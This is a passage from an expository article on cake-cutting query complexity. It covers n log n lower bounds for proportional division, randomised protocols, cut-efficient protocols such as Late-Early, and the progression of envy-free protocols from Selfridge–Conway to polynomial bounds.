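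For a long time, researchers focused mainly on the number of cuts. Robertson and Webb defended this in their 1998 textbook, arguing that nobody wants a fair share that is a pile of crumbs. The argument is weak if agents only mark the cake, because a protocol that gives each agent a connected piece then requires only n − 1 real cuts, however many marks the agents make. In *Cake Cutting Really is Not a Piece of Cake*, Edmonds and Pruhs consider heirs dividing an estate and see no reason why an heir would find an evaluation easier than a cut, so they count both.

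### A hidden ordering

Woeginger and Sgall proved the first lower bound of order n log n on the number of queries. It covers deterministic protocols that give each agent a connected piece. They constructed cakes that the referee can't divide fairly without discovering a secret ordering of the agents.

An agent's i-th mark is the point where the cake to its left is worth i/n to her. On these cakes, the first marks of all n agents lie in a tiny cluster, their second marks in another further right, and so on. Each agent's value sits in n + 1 narrow peaks, one at the left end of the cake and one around each of her marks. Each peak is worth 1/(n + 1), slightly less than a proportional share, so a connected piece has to reach from one cluster to the next to be proportional. The i-th piece from the left must end in cluster i and contain its owner's marks at both ends.

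In cluster i, the agents in positions 1 to i − 1 of the secret ordering have their marks first, followed by the agent in position i and then everyone else. The only proportional division therefore gives the i-th piece to the agent in position i.

Each query reveals little about this ordering. With eight agents, if the referee asks one of them for her third mark, the answer shows only whether her position is before, at or after 3. Cut queries for values other than multiples of 1/n don't help, because the answers fall in the same peaks. If the referee asks the agent to evaluate the cake up to another agent's third mark, the answer shows only whether her own third mark is to the left or right of it.

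Each query therefore has at most three outcomes that matter, and q queries have at most 3^q sequences of outcomes. The n! possible orderings all require different allocations, so

3^q ≥ n!, or q ≥ log₃(n!),

which grows in proportion to n log n. For particular group sizes, the bound compares with Even–Paz as follows (own calculation):

| Agents | Lower bound, connected pieces | Even–Paz without evaluations |
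|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 24 |
| 16 | 28 | 64 |
| 64 | 187 | 384 |
| 1,024 | 5,533 | 10,240 |

The same kind of counting argument gave the lower bound for approximate proportionality with yes-or-no questions. It works here, even though agents answer with real numbers, because the construction allows so few different answers.

Woeginger and Sgall also explain why the referee's queries must be restricted. A real number has infinitely many digits, so an agent could encode all her n − 1 marks in the position of a single cut. After one such cut from each agent, the referee could work out the result of last diminisher without further queries and call for the n − 1 cuts it requires, for a total of 2n − 1 cuts. Robertson–Webb queries prevent this because a truthful answer to a cut query is one particular mark.

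### Pieces made of several intervals

The hidden ordering is no obstacle if agents can receive more than one interval, because the referee can then give each agent two of her own peaks with O(n) cuts. Two peaks are worth 2/(n + 1) to their owner, which is at least 1/n, and different agents' peaks don't overlap except at the left end. Woeginger and Sgall couldn't extend their bound even to a circular cake, where one agent may in effect receive an interval at each end.

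Edmonds and Pruhs removed the restriction by considering each agent separately. The n pieces have a total length of at most 1, so fewer than half of them can be longer than 2/n. At least half the agents must therefore get a piece that is both thin (length at most 2/n) and rich (worth at least 1/n to its owner). Finding such a piece for one agent takes Ω(log n) queries in the worst case, so finding one for at least half the agents takes Ω(n log n).

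To make such pieces hard to find, Edmonds and Pruhs divide the cake into thirds, then each part into thirds again, until the intervals have length 2/n. At every step, one part gets half the value of the interval and the other two get a quarter each. With 1,458 agents there are six steps. An interval that gets a quarter every time is worth 1/4,096, well below the proportional share of 1/1,458; to be rich, an interval must get the half at least twice (own calculation). In large groups, a rich interval needs the half in about 40 percent of the steps, and the number of steps grows in proportion to log n.

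The referee doesn't know where the halves are, and in the proof an adversary settles the valuation only as it answers queries. Whenever a query begins or ends in some interval, the adversary gives that interval a quarter at every step not yet settled. The two endpoints of a query then reveal at most two halves on the way to any other interval. The referee therefore needs a number of queries proportional to log n to be sure that some interval has enough halves.

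The lower bound of order n log n still holds if pieces may be disconnected, because at least one interval in a thin, rich piece must have as much value per unit of length as the whole piece. It also holds if each agent need only get a fixed fraction of 1/n, or even as little as 1/n^1.9.

Together with the Even–Paz algorithm, this shows that deterministic proportional division takes order n log n queries. *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) shows that deterministic envy-free division takes order n³.

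### Randomised protocols

A randomised protocol can find a thin, rich piece quickly. Suppose an agent's marks divide the cake into n intervals that she values at 1/n each. Fewer than half of them can be longer than 2/n, so an interval picked at random is thin with probability greater than 1/2, and two cut queries can locate it. Edmonds and Pruhs point out that their argument for deterministic protocols therefore doesn't extend to randomised ones.

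The hidden ordering does survive randomisation. Woeginger and Sgall had left this as a question, and Edmonds and Pruhs had asserted it without a proof. The proof came in May 2026 from Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026), in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake*. They draw the secret ordering at random, with all n! orderings equally likely. Suppose that N orderings are still possible when the referee asks a cut query. The answer leaves a fraction a, b or c of them, depending on whether the agent's position is before, at or after the one in question. On average, the base-3 logarithm of the number of remaining orderings falls by

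−(a·log₃ a + b·log₃ b + c·log₃ c),

which is at most 1 and equals 1 only if the three fractions are equal. Getting from n! orderings down to one therefore takes at least log₃(n!) queries on average.

That covers every deterministic protocol on a random ordering. A randomised protocol is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average is at least as high, and its expected number of queries must be that high on some ordering. This last step is known as Yao's principle. In their abstract, the three authors state the bound for any randomised algorithm, but their proof covers only protocols that give out connected pieces. The proof needs this restriction because the referee could otherwise give each agent two peaks.

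The bound counts all queries, so it is compatible with a randomised protocol that uses only O(n) cuts in expectation, which Even and Paz published in 1984 alongside their deterministic one. The deterministic protocol asks all k agents in a group to mark their halfway points, although the cut depends only on the median mark. The randomised protocol finds the median by random selection, a standard method that doesn't require seeing every mark. The referee picks one agent at random, asks for her halfway point, and asks everyone else in the group to value the part to the left of it. Anyone who values that part at more than half has a halfway point further left. The referee then knows which side the median is on and repeats the step with only the agents whose marks are on that side.

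This takes on the order of log k marks on average instead of k. Most groups are small, so the marks add up to O(n). If splitting a group of k took exactly log₂ k marks, 1,024 agents would make 2,036 marks instead of 10,240 (own calculation). But the referee still asks for on the order of n evaluations in each of about log₂ n rounds, so the total number of queries is still on the order of n log n.

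*Balanced Allocations of Cake*, by Edmonds and Pruhs, gets below n log n to O(n) queries in total by guaranteeing each agent only a constant fraction of 1/n. Each agent divides the cake into αn intervals of equal value, where α is a large constant, and picks four of them at random. The referee tries to select one of the four for each agent so that no point of the cake lies in more than two selected intervals. This succeeds with at least some constant probability, and if it fails, everyone picks again. Where two selected intervals overlap, their owners divide the overlap by an ordinary protocol.

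The protocol needs several intervals per agent to select from. If each agent picked only one, some point would typically lie in about log n/log log n intervals, even if all the agents had the same valuation. The protocol also relies on exact answers and honest agents, because a referee can't easily check whether someone picked at random.

Mehra and Psomas cite this result when they write that randomised algorithms can bypass the n log n bound. The claim is true when each agent only needs to receive a constant fraction of 1/n, a guarantee for which every deterministic protocol still needs order n log n queries. It is false for exact proportionality with connected pieces. Nobody knows whether it holds for exact proportionality with disconnected pieces, and Arndt and colleagues call this one of the two most important open questions about proportional division.

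Randomisation also loses its advantage if agents can't mark the cake precisely. Edmonds and Pruhs prove that when cut answers may be wrong by a constant relative error, randomised protocols need Ω(n log n) queries to guarantee each agent just a constant fraction of 1/n, even if all evaluations are exact. In last diminisher, only one such error affects an agent's share, but in Even–Paz the errors of successive rounds multiply. With 1,024 agents, an error of 1 percent per round can grow to more than 10 percent (own calculation).

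### Counting only cuts

Steinhaus raised the problem of the smallest number of cuts in 1948. Even and Paz proved that the minimum is three cuts for three agents and four cuts for four agents, and that n − 1 cuts are never enough for three or more agents. Webb showed that five agents need six cuts. Even and Paz conjectured in 1984 that no deterministic protocol could use only O(n) cuts, and in 1998 Robertson and Webb wrote that they would bet against any substantial improvement on n·log₂ n.

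The lower bounds on queries left this conjecture open, and Woeginger and Sgall noticed that their own hard cakes need far fewer cuts when evaluations are not counted. Once the referee has found one agent's position i, everyone else can evaluate the cake up to that agent's i-th mark. This shows who comes before her and who comes after, which splits the problem into two smaller ones. O(n log log n) cuts are then enough for these cakes.

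For arbitrary cakes, O(n) cuts are enough if each agent's guaranteed share can be slightly below 1/n. One protocol guarantees everyone (1 − ε)/n with at most 2⌈1/ε⌉(n − 1) cuts. The constant is large, though. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 20(n − 1), which is below n·log₂ n only for about a million agents or more (own calculation).

Arndt and colleagues tried to prove the conjecture. They succeeded, at least for connected pieces, for protocols that deal with one position at a time, as last diminisher and Even–Paz do when they ask every agent in a group for the same mark. Their argument failed for protocols that ask one agent for several marks in a row, so they designed one, which they call Late-Early, and it refuted the conjecture.

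### Late-early pieces

An agent is early at j if her j-th mark is among the j leftmost of all n agents' j-th marks, and late otherwise. Everyone is late at 0 and early at n, so each agent is late at some j and early at j + 1. The interval between her j-th and (j + 1)-th marks is a late-early piece, and it is worth exactly 1/n to her.

In the example cake, Ann, Bo and Cy have their first marks at 0.185, 0.222 and 0.481 and their second marks at 0.399, 0.519 and 0.778. Bo's mark is second from the left both times, so he is late at 1 and early at 2, and [0.222, 0.519] is a late-early piece. If Bo takes it, Ann can have everything to the left, worth 0.40 to her, and Cy can have everything to the right, worth about 0.63 to Cy (own calculation).

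Such a piece always leaves enough other agents willing to share the cake on each side. Since its owner is late at j, at least j other agents have earlier j-th marks, and they value the cake to the left of the piece at j/n or more. Since she is early at j + 1, at least n − j − 1 others have later (j + 1)-th marks, and they value the cake to the right at (n − j − 1)/n or more. If every other agent is satisfied with at least one side, the referee can send j of them left and the rest right, and both groups meet the abundance condition.

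To test whether an agent is early at j, the referee asks her for one mark and asks the others to evaluate the cake there. Binary search would find a late-early piece in about log₂ n marks, but if the piece were always near an end of the cake, each search would remove only a few agents, and the marks could again add up to order n log n.

Late-Early uses a doubling search instead. It tests positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from both ends, and begins a binary search only when it has a late position and an early one to search between. The number of marks is then proportional to the logarithm of the smaller group's size, so uneven splits are cheap. Even splits cost more, but they soon leave only small groups. If C(n) is the largest number of cut queries for n agents, then

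C(n) ≤ max over j of [C(j) + C(n − j) + O(log min(j, n − j))],

and Arndt and colleagues show by induction that C(n) is O(n).

### When an agent fits on neither side

The difficulty is that some agents may be satisfied with neither side. Suppose agent 1 values the cake uniformly, and agent 2 spreads all her value evenly between 0.30 and 0.45. Agents 3 and 4 each spread 0.4 of their value over the first quarter of the cake and 0.6 over the second half. Agent 1 has the third of the four first marks and the second of the four second marks, so [1/4, 1/2] is a late-early piece. But if agent 1 takes it, agent 2 places no value on the rest of the cake.

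Agent 2 is what Arndt and colleagues call an inside player, because both her marks fall inside the piece. Agents 3 and 4 are outside players, with one mark on each side of the piece, and would be satisfied with either the left or the right. There are always at least as many outside players as inside players, because at least j agents come before the owner of the piece at j and at most j come before her at j + 1. Removing the agents who appear in both counts leaves the outside players in the first count and the inside players in the second. So whenever an agent fits on neither side, another fits on both, which gives the referee some freedom.

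Late-Early uses that freedom by not handing out the late-early piece yet. In the example, the referee cuts only at 1/4 and gives agent 3 the left piece, which she values at 0.4. The other three share the rest. Abundance would require each of them to value it at 3/4 or more, but agent 4 values it at only 0.6. A proportional division still exists, because agent 2 could take the slice from 1/4 to 0.3375, which she values at 1/4. The remainder is worth 0.66 to agent 1 and 0.60 to agent 4, more than the 1/2 that two agents need (own calculation).

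This suggests a weaker invariant, which Arndt and colleagues call the subsistence condition. In a group of k agents, some may value their part of the cake at only (k − 1)/n. The others value it at k/n or more, and one of them could take a slice worth 1/n from the left end and leave a group that satisfies abundance. Last diminisher would find that agent by asking everyone for a mark, which takes k cut queries. Late-Early starts another search within the group instead of looking for that agent, and the proof shows that every group it creates also satisfies the subsistence condition.

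The full protocol searches with two agents at once, both of whom value their part at k/n or more. It looks for a position where at least one of them is late and both are early at the next position. It then cuts at the later of their two marks. This puts one of them on each side, so neither new group consists only of agents who may be short of value. If the leftmost first mark or the rightmost last mark in the group belongs to one of the two, she takes a slice from that end.

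This is consistent with the lower bound on queries because each test may require an evaluation from everyone in the group, and the O(n²) evaluations more than make up for the smaller number of cuts. On the cakes with a hidden ordering, a single mark followed by evaluations from everyone else can yield n − 1 yes-or-no answers. The referee can therefore distinguish n! orderings with far fewer than n log n cuts.

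Fewer evaluations may also be enough. In August 2026, the fair-division researcher Nisarg Shah announced a deterministic protocol, found with the help of GPT-5.6-Sol, that uses O(n) cuts and O(n^(1 + ε)) evaluations for any fixed ε > 0, with constants that depend on ε. In October, Arndt and colleagues could not find a public proof. They ask whether a single protocol can use O(n) cuts and only O(n log n) evaluations, which would match the lower bound on total queries and achieve the smallest possible order of cuts.

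## Why envy-free division needs more queries

An agent who leaves the Even–Paz protocol keeps her proportional share whatever the others do, but she may later envy someone who stays, as Ann envied Bo. To prevent this, the referee must either keep asking her about the rest of the cake or make sure before she leaves that no division of the rest can make her envious.

### When an agent can leave

Suppose that an envy-free allocation gives out part of the cake and leaves a residue R. Agent i's advantage over agent j is v_i(A_i) − v_i(A_j), the amount by which she prefers her own piece. She dominates j if

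v_i(A_i) − v_i(A_j) ≥ v_i(R).

If agent i dominates agent j, then j could receive the whole residue without making i envious. An agent who dominates everyone sharing the residue can therefore take her piece and leave. Those who stay won't envy her, since they didn't before and their own pieces can only grow.

John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a protocol for three agents around 1960 that uses domination once. With Ann as the first cutter, it works like this:

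1. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. Bo trims his favourite piece until it ties with his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
3. Cy takes any of the three pieces. Bo chooses next, but must take the trimmed piece if it is still there. Ann gets the last piece, which is always an untrimmed one.
4. Bo or Cy, whichever of them doesn't have the trimmed piece, cuts the trimmings into three parts of equal value. The holder of the trimmed piece picks a part first, then Ann, then the person who cut them.

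On the example cake, Ann cuts at 0.185 and 0.399. Bo likes the right-hand piece best and trims it at 0.733. The agents now value the parts as follows (own calculation):

| | Left piece | Middle piece | Trimmed right piece | Trimmings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.285 | 0.048 |
| Bo | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.160 |
| Cy | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.341 | 0.400 |

Cy takes the trimmed piece, Bo the middle one and Ann the left one. Nobody envies anyone at this point, but the trimmings have not been allocated, and Cy values them more than any of the three pieces. To Ann, the trimmed piece and the trimmings together are worth 1/3, the same as her own piece, so she dominates Cy, meaning she would not envy Cy even if Cy got all the trimmings. Bo cuts the trimmings into three parts that he values equally, and Cy picks first, then Ann, then Bo. Ann does not envy Bo because she picks before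 him, and Bo envies nobody because the parts are equal to him. The trimmings are all lemon, so each agent gets a third of the value they place on them. The final shares are 0.349 for Ann, 0.334 for Bo and 0.474 for Cy.

This takes at most five cuts and, according to *An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (2018), at most 14 queries.

Ann's domination of Cy takes no extra queries because all the trimmings come from Cy's piece. With four or more agents, the trimmings may come from several pieces, and the cutter may value them at more than her advantage over any one agent. The referee can divide the trimmings in the same way, which shrinks the residue without reducing anyone's advantage, but this may take many rounds. Ye and Bai (2026) explain in *Cutting Down the Tower* that one round of the standard method is only guaranteed to reduce the cutter's value for the residue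 to (n − 2)/n of its previous value. If there are ten agents and her advantage over one of them is a millionth of the residue, she may need 62 rounds to dominate that agent (own calculation). Advantages can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every cake. If an advantage is exactly zero, shrinking the residue may never help, so the referee has to create an advantage first, and most of the work in envy-free protocols goes into doing this.

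### Checking every pair

The referee can stop only when the answers rule out envy under every valuation that fits them. Procaccia used this in *Thou Shalt Covet Thy Neighbor's Cake* (2009) to prove that envy-free division takes Ω(n²) queries. This was the first proof that envy-freeness is harder to achieve than proportionality.

Suppose all agents answer as if they valued the cake uniformly. Agent i's answers divide the cake into intervals whose values the referee knows. He doesn't know how the value is distributed inside an interval, and all of it could lie in a tiny part. A query has two endpoints, so it increases the number of agent i's intervals by at most two.

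Agent i's piece is certain to have only the value of the intervals that lie entirely inside it. If one of her intervals is worth more than this, it can't lie entirely inside her piece, so someone else owns part of it. That part may contain all of the interval's value, so agent i may envy its owner. To rule this out, the certain value of her piece must be at least the value of each of her intervals.

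At least half the agents get a piece no longer than 2/n, as in Edmonds and Pruhs's bound for proportionality. For such an agent, every interval must also have length at most 2/n, so she has at least n/2 intervals, which takes about n/4 queries. Across half the agents, this makes at least about n²/8 queries. With 100 agents, the minimum is about 1,250 queries, while Even–Paz finds a proportional division with 672 (own calculation).

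Procaccia's argument counts queries agent by agent, while Mehra and Psomas go through pairs of agents and get a larger number. If all answers are uniform, everyone can be sure of 1/n only if every piece has length exactly 1/n. Agent i then values her own piece at exactly 1/n, so envy-freeness requires her to value every other piece at exactly 1/n too. If none of her intervals lies entirely inside agent j's piece, that piece could be worth nothing to her, and another piece would then be worth more than 1/n. She therefore needs at least one interval inside each of the n pieces, which takes at least (n − 1)/2 queries. Across all agents, the total is at least n(n − 1)/2, or 4,950 for 100 agents. With fewer queries, the referee can't tell what some agent j's piece is worth to some agent i.

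These arguments concern the number of queries needed to check a division. Given a division into connected pieces, the referee can check proportionality with n evaluations, one for each agent's own piece. Checking envy-freeness may take on the order of n² queries, and n(n − 1) evaluations are always enough. Since a connected envy-free division always exists, any queries a protocol needs beyond the order of n² must be used to find such a division (own derivation).

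Procaccia thought the true bound was probably higher and suggested looking at several agents at once. In December 2026, Ye and ten other contributors posted a proof that deterministic protocols need Ω(n³) queries. They hide a digit for each group of agents in tiny differences in value, and a protocol needs on the order of n² queries to read one digit. The bound holds even if all valuations are arbitrarily close to uniform and the pieces may consist of any number of intervals.

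### Randomised protocols

Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that a randomised protocol, which could check only some pairs, still needs Ω(n²) queries on average, even if it only has to succeed with some fixed probability.

Their proof also starts with uniform valuations, for which every piece must have length 1/n. Treat the cake as a circle, and choose an agent and an arc slightly longer than 1/n at random. Change that agent's valuation by adding a little value in a narrow spot inside the arc and subtracting the same amount evenly over the whole arc. If no query to her has an endpoint in the arc, her answers stay the same, so the referee gives out the same pieces. The piece containing the spot is shorter than the arc, so it gains more value than it loses. Unless the agent owns that piece, she now envies its owner.

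A query goes to the right agent with probability 1/n, and one of its two endpoints falls in the arc with probability at most about 2/n. Each query therefore detects the change with probability at most about 2/n², so the protocol needs on the order of n² queries for a good chance of detecting it. If the protocol must succeed with probability p, the expected number of queries is at least n(np − 1)/2. For p = 1 this is n(n − 1)/2, the same as in the pair-by-pair argument. For 100 agents and p = 1/2, it is 2,450 (own calculation).

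The same lower bound holds for chores. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi also give a randomised protocol for chores that uses O(n¹² log n) expected queries. They prove that there is no bound on the expected number of queries for mixed cakes, and the proof also applies to α-envy-freeness for any α above 0 and ε-envy-freeness for any ε below 1.

### From a tower of exponents to a polynomial

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the first step-by-step protocol for four or more agents in 1995, more than thirty years after Selfridge and Conway's work. It works for any number of agents and always stops, but the number of cuts it makes has no bound that holds for all valuations. Gasarch recalls that in 1990 he and two others working on the problem believed that no bounded protocol existed, and that two of the three tried to prove it.

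Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a bounded protocol in 2016. Their bound is n^(n^(n^(n^(n^n)))), a tower of six n's. For four agents, even a tower of three fours, 4^(4^4), has 155 digits. In 2023, Georgy Sokolov modified the protocol and reduced the bound to n^(8n²(1 + o(1))), where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows.

Ye and Bai brought the bound down to n^O(1)·2^n in September 2026. Aziz and Mackenzie had needed a huge number of partial allocations because an agent's advantage could be tiny compared with the residue, and because two agents might need the referee to redistribute the same partial allocation in different ways. Ye and Bai first arrange for every advantage to be either very small or very large. If an advantage is very small, the referee can add a little cake to the other piece so that the agent will accept that piece in exchange for her own. If it is very large, he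 can shrink the residue until it is smaller than the advantage. To avoid conflicts, they set aside partial allocations that are useful to a pair of agents with too few alternatives, and deal with that pair in another way. Each remaining pair can then have its own partial allocation. A polynomial number of partial allocations is enough, and the factor 2^n comes from the routine that produces them.

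A month later, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, replaced that routine with a randomised one. It compensates envious agents with small pieces of cake, each with exactly the intended value to its recipient and a nearly predictable value to everyone else. The final allocation is always exactly envy-free, and only the number of queries depends on chance. The average number is at most Õ(n³⁰) for every set of valuations, where the tilde omits logarithmic factors. Aziz reports that Mackenzie and Suzuki had improved this to Õ(n⁵) by 12 November. That month, Aziz published the first deterministic protocol with a polynomial bound.

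| Protocol | Date | Bound on queries |
|---|---|---|
| Selfridge and Conway, three agents | about 1960 | 14 |
| Brams and Taylor | 1995 | finite, but no bound in n |
| Aziz and Mackenzie | 2016 | tower of six n's |
| Sokolov | 2023 | n^(8n²(1 + o(1))) |
| Ye and Bai | September 2026 | n^O(1)·2^n |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki | October 2026 | Õ(n³⁰) on average |
| Aziz | November 2026 | O(n⁶ log n) |
| Ye | December 2026 | O(n³) |

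### How Aziz's protocol works

Aziz's protocol works in rounds. Each round preserves the existing dominations and adds at least one, so after at most about n² rounds, everyone outside some group dominates all of its members. The outsiders leave, and the group divides the residue by the same method.

A round begins with a routine called Core. One agent, the cutter, divides the residue into n pieces that she values equally. The referee then trims some of these pieces so that he can give each agent a different one without envy. At least one piece stays whole, so to avoid envy the cutter must get a piece worth 1/n of the residue to her. Her advantages over the other agents add up to her value for the trimmings, which form the new residue, so her advantage over at least one agent is at least 1/(n − 1) of that value. If Ann is the cutter and the referee trims from the right, Core produces the three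 pieces in the Selfridge–Conway table.

If the referee runs Core n times, each time on the remaining cake and with a different cutter, everyone gets a proportional share and nobody envies anybody. Each agent gets at least 1/n of what Core hands out before her turn as cutter, and 1/n of the remaining cake on her turn. Domination is needed only to allocate the cake left after the n runs.

The next routine, reassignment, is used when the cutter has an advantage over an agent she already dominates, which doesn't help her. The referee then looks for an advantage over someone the cutter doesn't yet dominate, and if necessary creates one by moving the new pieces around a cycle of agents. For example, suppose Ann cuts the residue into three pieces that she values at 1 each, while Bo and Cy both value them at 1, 1 and 4. Core gives Ann and Bo the first two pieces and Cy the last quarter of the third.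 If Ann already dominates Cy, her new advantage over him adds nothing. But Bo and Cy value all three new pieces equally, so the referee can swap theirs. Ann values Bo's new piece at only 1/4, which gives her an advantage of 3/4 over him. This equals her value for the new residue, so she now dominates Bo as well (adapted from Aziz's example).

In general, moving the pieces creates a little envy. The referee chooses the cycle so that the useful advantage is at least 4n² − 1 times as large as any envy it creates, both measured against the agent's value for the residue. The third routine, repair, removes the envy and hands out nearly all of the residue in shares that everyone values almost equally. The advantage hardly changes, but the residue's value falls below it, which creates the new domination.

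After Core, for example, Cy has an advantage of 0.230 over Ann and 0.193 over Bo, and values the residue at 0.400. These advantages are already large enough that nothing needs to move. If the referee picks Cy's advantage over Ann, repair leaves at most 1/72 of the residue, and its additions to the three pieces differ by at most 1/216 of the residue in anyone's valuation. Cy then dominates both Ann and Bo. Bo's advantage over Ann was only 0.0033, but at least 0.0025 of it remains, and he values the remaining residue at no more than 0.0022. Bo and Cy therefore both dominate Ann, so after one more run of Core, Ann can have everything that is left (own calculation).

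Repair must leave the agents' existing bundles intact, because cutting into them could destroy earlier dominations. To protect a bundle, the referee places n − 1 small buffers of cake before it, adds a large part of the residue after it, and trims the resulting row starting with the buffers. Each buffer is worth about twice the envy that repair has to remove.

The cut never gets past the buffers. We can show this by counting the whole buffers left in front of each bundle, with a count of −1 if the cut has entered the bundle itself. At least one bundle keeps all n − 1 buffers. If another had a count of −1, some count in between would be missing, because n bundles cannot cover all n + 1 possible counts. Every bundle above this gap would have at least one more whole buffer than any bundle below it. This extra buffer outweighs any envy, so the original owners of the bundles above the gap would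 not want any of those below. The agents who want a bundle below the gap would then not outnumber those bundles. This is a contradiction, because the trimming routine shortens a set of pieces only while more agents want them than there are pieces in the set.

Repair may have to remove envy as small as (4n²)^−(n + 1) of the residue, which is about 10⁻²⁹ for ten agents. Aziz's repair routine takes a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of this fraction, so such precision is practical.

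### Trimming by medians

Both Core and repair depend on trimming, which made earlier protocols use an exponential number of queries. The referee must shorten the popular pieces just enough to prevent envy. For each shortened piece, some agent who holds a different piece must value the two equally, and a chain of such ties must lead back to a whole piece. If every agent values every part of the cake, only one set of lengths meets these conditions.

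Finding the correct values would be easy if the referee knew which agent should get which piece. He would start with no upper limit on how much each agent values her own piece. In each round, he would shorten every piece until no agent valued it above her current limit, then lower each agent's limit to her value for what was left of her own piece. After n rounds, the limits would equal the correct values.

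The referee doesn't know which of the n! possible assignments is right, so Aziz runs this calculation for all of them at once. Different assignments require queries at different points, but the referee rounds these points up to a small shared grid, so a single table of answers works for every assignment. Rounding up never pushes the estimates from a correct assignment below the true values. The estimates from most other assignments end up at or below the true values, so the median estimate for each agent is never too high.

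A test then shows whether the medians are the true values. If they aren't, it identifies an agent whose median is too low. The referee can then discard at least half of the assignments, those whose estimate for that agent is at or below the median. Ten agents have 3,628,800 possible assignments, so 22 phases are enough (own calculation). Each phase takes O(n⁴) queries, so a complete trim takes O(n⁵ log n).

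The number of queries is polynomial, but the referee has to keep track of up to n! assignments, so his computation is not polynomial. Mackenzie and Suzuki's randomised protocol needs only polynomial computation on average.

The protocol has O(n²) rounds, so it uses O(n⁷ log n) queries in total. Aziz links this theorem to a proof checked in Lean, a programming language for computer-verified proofs. An appendix gives a separate proof of the stronger O(n⁶ log n) bound, based on a note from Procaccia. The protocol in that proof runs Core several times with the same cutter and combines the results to find a dominated group faster, so it needs only O(n) trims.

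### The gap between the two criteria

Ye and the other contributors reduced the upper bound to O(n³), which matches their lower bound. Their protocol permanently settles each of the n² comparisons between an agent and a bundle, using an average of O(n) queries per comparison. Gasarch reports that the eleven contributors used the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra and plan to publish a human-written version.

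Like the n log n bound for proportionality, n³ is polynomial, so envy-freeness is more feasible for large groups than the earlier tower of exponents suggested. It still needs many more queries than proportionality. Ignoring constant factors, doubling a large group slightly more than doubles the number of queries for proportionality, but multiplies it by eight for envy-freeness. Randomised protocols need between n² and n³ queries for envy-freeness, where the upper bound holds because a deterministic protocol is also a randomised one that makes no use of chance. The n² lower bound is still more than Even–Paz needs for proportionality.

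Mehra and Psomas introduced a series of criteria that lie between the two. An allocation is CHB-k, short for "complement harmonically bounded", if for every group S of s ≤ k agents and every agent i in S, the pieces outside the group are together worth at most

(n − s)/(n − s + 1)

to agent i. In a complete allocation, this means that the group's own pieces are together worth at least 1/(n − s + 1) to her. That would be a proportional share if the group counted as a single person. For s = 1 it is 1/n, so CHB-1 is proportionality.

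Every complete envy-free allocation is CHB-n. If agent i envies nobody, she values each of the n − s pieces outside the group at no more than her own piece, and so at no more than all of the group's pieces together. The group therefore holds at least 1/(n − s + 1) of the cake's value. The converse is false. With three agents, CHB-2 adds to proportionality only the condition that nobody values another agent's piece at more than 1/2. The Even–Paz division satisfies this condition even though Ann envies Bo in that division. The division in which each agent has one flavour violates it, because Ann values Bo's chocolate at 0.60.

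CHB-2 already requires Ω(n²) queries. If all answers are uniform, agent i's own piece is worth exactly 1/n to her. Her piece and any other agent's piece must together be worth at least 1/(n − 1) to her, so every other piece must be worth at least 1/(n(n − 1)). The referee therefore has to check every pair, although he only needs to show that each piece has some small value. So the number of queries jumps from n log n to n² at the first condition on pairs, which is much weaker than envy-freeness.

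Mehra and Psomas give a protocol for CHB-n with O(n⁴) queries. The referee finds an approximately perfect division for n agents and n/3 imaginary ones, in which every real agent values every piece at between 1/(2n) and 1/n. He offers n of these pieces to the agents and joins the others into a residue. Each agent marks the residue at the point where the part to its left, together with her favourite piece on offer, is worth 1/n to her. The agent with the leftmost mark takes that part and her favourite piece and leaves, as in last diminisher, and the last agent takes the rest. Everyone gets at least 1/n and values every other piece at 1/(2n) or more, which is enough for CHB-n.

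In 2025, this protocol used far fewer queries than any known protocol for envy-freeness. The new O(n³) protocol uses even fewer, and since its allocations are envy-free, they are also CHB-n. The number of queries needed for every criterion from CHB-2 to CHB-n now lies between n² and n³ (own derivation).

A stricter series, CLB-k or "complement linearly bounded", requires each such group's pieces to be worth at least s/n to each of its members. CLB-1 is again proportionality, but CLB-2 has no bounded protocol for three or more agents. Suppose that n is even, and that half the agents have one valuation and half have another. If we pair each agent of one kind with one of the other, both members of a pair must value their two pieces together at 2/n or more. Since the n/2 pairs share the whole cake, all these values must be exactly 2/n. The protocol would then have to divide the cake into parts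 worth exactly 2/n under both valuations, which no bounded protocol can do. From k = n/2 upwards, CLB-k implies envy-freeness, and CLB-n means that every agent values her own piece at 1/n or more and every other piece at 1/n or less. Envy-freeness has a polynomial protocol even though these stronger criteria have no bounded one.

### When everyone answers at once

The two criteria also differ if the referee can't ask follow-up questions. Suppose he sends every agent the same fixed list of values, and they all reply at once by marking the points where the cake, measured from the left end, reaches each value for them.

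For proportionality, it is enough for each agent to mark the points where the cake to the left is worth 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n to her. The referee gives the first piece to the agent with the leftmost first mark. The second piece runs from there to the leftmost second mark among the other agents and goes to the agent who made it, and so on. The last agent gets the rest. Counting the ends of the cake as marks, each piece contains the interval between two consecutive marks of the agent who gets it, so it is worth at least 1/n to her. This takes n(n − 1) marks, more than Even–Paz, but only one round.

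Exact envy-freeness is impossible in this model for three agents, no matter how long the list is (own derivation). Suppose all three valuations are almost uniform, but Ann's value leans very slightly to the left and Cy's to the right. Then, for every value on the list, Ann's mark comes just before Bo's, which comes just before Cy's. An envy-free division would require everyone to value every piece at almost exactly 1/3, so there is almost no room for uncertainty.

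Wherever the owner of the cake changes, the agent who owns neither side must have a mark exactly at the cut. Otherwise the cut would divide one of her intervals between the two others, all its value might lie on one side, and she might envy that side's owner. The two owners have no marks there, so the cut lies inside an interval of each. Each owner can hold only a sliver of that interval, because all its value might lie in the neighbour's part. The left owner's mark must therefore come just before the cut and the right owner's just after it. Since the marks are always in the order Ann, Bo, Cy, the left owner is always Ann and the right owner is always Cy. Bo never gets any cake, so the division can't be envy-free.

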